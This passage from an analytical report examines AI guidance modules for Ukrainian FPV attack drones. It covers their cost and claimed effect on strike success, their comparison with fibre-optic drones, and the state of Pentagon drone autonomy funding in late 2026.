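Most of the modules go on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot steers by live video, usually to crash an explosive into a target. The end of the flight is the hardest part because Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, and hills and buildings can block the radio signal. These details come from CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study based on dozens of interviews with drone makers and Ukrainian officials.

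The pilot flies a drone fitted with a module to the area, finds a target and marks it in the video from outside the jammer's reach. Software then tracks the target from image to image and steers the drone into it, so the drone can continue without the operator link. One widely used system, the VGI-9, also has a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction while it crosses a jammed area. The pilot has to switch this on, and still has to find the target on the far side.

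The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes the best-documented module, the TFL-1. It consists of a camera and a small computer, and CSIS put its price at $50 to $100. The company says the module flies the drone for the last 500 metres and adds 10–20% to the drone's cost, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (2025). Ukrainska Pravda's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025) gave the price of a drone with the module installed as 18,500 hryvnias, about $450 at the time, which fits the company's figure. The newspaper converted the price to $382, apparently at the euro rate.

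In the same article, the company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, predicted that most drones at the front would have similar systems within six to nine months. DroneXL (2026) reported that by July 2026 Ukrainian factories were fitting the company's modules to tens of thousands of drones a month. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024, or about 165,000 a month, and its output has grown since, so the company's modules probably go into a substantial minority of new drones. That is still a large increase from 2024, when Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of that year's production.

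In 2025 the Pentagon gave Auterion, a US-German software company, a $50 million contract to supply Ukraine with 33,000 "strike kits" by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Euromaidan Press' *FT*. That is about $1,500 each, at least 15 times the price of TFL-1. Militarnyi's *Ukraine to Receive 33,000 AI-Based Guidance Modules for Drones* reported that the order was ten times larger than Auterion's previous one. The kit is the Skynode S, a small computer with a camera and a radio that can detect, track and follow moving targets, according to DroneXL (2025). These reports describe a planned delivery and give no success rate in combat.

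### How much the modules improve success rates

The most quoted figure comes from CSIS, which reported that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. These numbers are estimates that several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on, but some of the interviewees sell the technology. CSIS also said the change makes strikes three to four times more likely to succeed, while its percentages imply a factor of 3.5 to 8.

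The improvement also depends on the pilot's skill. According to the same study, highly skilled pilots already hit their targets 30–50% of the time without a module, so a rate of 70–80% would be only about 1.4 to 2.7 times better for them. Because a module takes over only after the pilot has found a target, a success rate counted from that moment would leave out every drone lost on the way.

UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* reported that the TFL-1 hit the target in all ten early trial launches. Ukraine's Nemesis brigade then bought 100 modules and reported success in about half of its first 20 combat uses. With so few flights, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 73%, which is compatible with what skilled pilots achieve unaided and, barely, with CSIS's 70–80%. The manufacturer claims an improvement of two to four times,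 according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter on Ukrainian weapons. The modules probably help, especially less experienced pilots, but nobody has published a comparison of similar crews flying with and without them.

### Completing a whole mission is harder

REMA aimed to automate more than the final approach to a target. In the earlier road junction example, jamming began 3 km from the target, so a module that flies only the last 500 metres would not help.

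The Fourth Law still has much left to do. Azhnyuk described five stages to CSIS. Guiding the drone over the last stretch is only the first, and navigating without GPS is the fourth. The developers of another add-on, the ZIR kit, have gone further in testing. A drone using camera images in place of GPS made a three-mile flight on a test range and returned to its starting point. That is close to what REMA wanted, but a test range is much easier than a battlefield.

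Ukraine's long-range attack drones automatically follow long preset routes through jamming. CSIS found that a typical route has more than 1,000 waypoints and crosses a 60-km belt of Russian electronic warfare systems. The drone finds its position by comparing what its sensors detect with stored satellite and terrain data. However, these are purpose-built aircraft, and each mission needs lengthy preparation. An operator of one model, the Lyutyi, said he receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages, and the final approach is still mainly manual. The FPV modules automate that final approach instead of the long flight before it.

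Reconnaissance, REMA's main planned use, also relies largely on autonomy built in by the maker. The American company Skydio raised the maximum height at which its X10D can navigate without GPS from 30 metres to 300. Shield AI, another American company, demonstrated its V-BAT drone in Ukraine in 2024 with software that estimates position from cameras and motion sensors. The V-BAT flew 95 km into contested territory, found a Russian air defence battery and sent back its coordinates for a rocket strike. The mission was more demanding than any DARPA has reported from REMA, though the drone evidently had a working link when it sent the coordinates.

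In 2025, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, described a similar division of labour on the Russian side. Russian developers say their Tyuvik attack drone can strike by itself, but only after an operator has chosen the target.

### Fibre-optic cable as the rival answer

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a glass or plastic fibre behind it as it flies. Commands and video travel through the fibre as light, so there is no radio link to jam and the drone needs no autonomy to keep working. Russia was the first to use such drones widely, according to the Kyiv Independent. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says the drones helped make Ukraine's position in Russia's Kursk region unsustainable before Ukrainian troops withdrew in March 2025. That August, Euromaidan Press (2025) reported that Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, had acknowledged that Russia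 led in both the number and range of these drones.

Ukraine then bought far more fiber-optic drones than it had AI drones in its early purchases. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total*, Ukrainian forces received 374,000 through the main procurement agency in 2025 and more than 92% of that number again by April 2026. Average monthly deliveries therefore rose from about 31,000 to at least 86,000. The 2025 total equals about a fifth of all the drones Ukraine built in 2024, but a smaller share of 2025 production, which had grown.

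The range of a fibre-optic drone depends on the length of its cable. The Atlantic Council gives a range of more than 30 km, and an expert quoted in RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) said some cables reached 50 km. These ranges are comparable with the 40 km DroneXL gives for the Kolibri 10 Advance, a new FPV drone with a Fourth Law module.

Fibre takes up more of a drone's payload. According to The Moscow Times (2026), the canister can weigh up to 5 kg, which leaves less capacity for explosives and makes the drone easier to see and shoot down. Samuel Bendett, an analyst quoted by the European security think tank CEPA, said the spool makes these drones larger, heavier and slower. The used fibre also shines in sunlight, and a pilot told the Kyiv Independent that it can lead the enemy back to the launch site.

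The price of fibre is also unstable, and Ukraine's defence ministry said it had fluctuated by a factor of two to six. 404 Media, a technology news site, reported that both armies depend on Chinese fibre and that exports to Russia peaked at 717.5 million metres in November 2025, enough for about 36,000 drones with 20-km spools. A TFL-1 costs less than $100 and weighs far less than a large spool.

Fibre clearly gives the pilot more control. The pilot keeps a sharp picture until impact and can choose another target or call off the attack if civilians appear. With a VGI-9, the pilot can make small corrections after marking the target, but only while the radio link survives. Fibre also delivers reconnaissance pictures immediately.

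Ukraine has also used satellite links to keep pilots connected, putting Starlink antennas on some attack drones. An analyst told 404 Media that one antenna now costs less than the longest fibre spools and that jamming it is impractical for Russia. DARPA was right that drones needed a way to survive jamming, but keeping the pilot connected has proved at least as important as onboard autonomy. Autonomy is most useful when the flight is too long for a cable, the drone is too small to carry one, or a satellite link is too expensive or unreliable.

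### One module for many drones, and how often to update it

Ukraine's experience partly supports the idea of a common add-on. The Fourth Law told CSIS that it had integrated its module with drones from dozens of manufacturers. However, nearly all of these drones are FPV quadcopters with a similar layout and a standard place for the camera. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reported that the TFL-1 could not be used on fixed-wing drones because the company had concentrated on the most common type. REMA aimed at a much broader range of drones.

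Even within one family, each new type of drone needs manual adjustments to take the ZIR kit, and CSIS found that integration takes from several weeks to a month. If REMA's adapter had needed as much work, one team could have added only one type of drone in each one-month spiral and would have needed up to 20 months to connect 20 types. DARPA wanted a self-adjusting adapter to avoid this work, but the Ukrainian modules show that a simpler add-on can sell in large numbers if the drones are similar enough.

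The case for frequent updates is stronger, at least for software that recognises targets. Russian troops change their decoys and camouflage, so Ukrainian developers keep retraining their software on new battlefield images. They favour small models because these are quicker to retrain. This does not show that a month is the right interval, and retraining a recognition model takes less work than releasing a new mission program for every supported drone.

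Monthly software releases cannot fix problems that need new hardware, such as a different radio or a fibre-optic link. Skydio's older X2 used fixed radio frequencies because the company had designed it to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when jamming was a minor concern. It performed badly in Ukraine in 2022. Skydio staff visited the country more than 30 times over the next two years while developing the X10D.

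### What the Pentagon buys now

The Pentagon's largest recent drone proposal is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which took over from Replicator, a Biden-era initiative to buy thousands of cheap, expendable drones. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the group for fiscal 2027, up from $225.9 million the year before, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026).

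Only $1 billion of that was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets Congress pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. The analyst Todd Harrison noted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request* that the Pentagon planned to spread this money over five years. That would be about $10.7 billion a year, so the yearly increase would be smaller than the total suggests.

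Congress has not provided the larger sum. In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee included the $1 billion in its bill, according to its *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026). Defense One's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (2026) reported that by August three of the four defence spending committees had released bills and none had taken up the reconciliation request. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected to the method, arguing in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that one-time money cannot replace steady annual funding.

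Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion in October (Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). After the November elections, McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, judged a reconciliation bill unlikely. Later that month, Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" to pass one (Beinart (2026), in *Coons*).

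In early December the government was running on a stopgap law that held agencies at fiscal 2026 levels until 11 December and blocked new defence production (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*). At that rate, DAWG would receive about $45 million for the ten weeks the law covers.

It is hard to tell how much of this money would buy autonomy itself. When a drone comes with autonomy built in, its price includes the software. DAWG is also testing separate software, which a Pentagon budget official called "orchestration tools for autonomy". DAWG's director, Lt. Gen. Steven Marks, said in September that all of its systems are classified. The clearest public example of the Pentagon paying to add autonomy to other makers' drones is the Auterion contract, which was worth twice REMA's $25 million ceiling but equipped Ukraine's drones.

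Marks wants common standards and control interfaces, but he also wants fewer kinds of drone. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026), he described a special forces unit that was using six to eight systems, each requiring different skills, and said the military should choose one or two. Having so few would remove much of the reason for an adapter. A common interface saved 170 pieces of work in the earlier example of 20 drone types and ten missions, but it would save only eight with two drone types.

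No public requirement for a REMA-style adapter has emerged from the 2027 budget debate. The House spending bill mandates a "Modular Open Systems Approach", which means designing equipment so that parts from different suppliers connect through agreed interfaces. The House Armed Services Committee's defence policy bill includes a section on standards for networked, autonomous systems among its Army provisions. Such rules could make it easier to change the software on future drones, but they would not by themselves enable a drone already in stock to finish its mission when jamming cuts the link.
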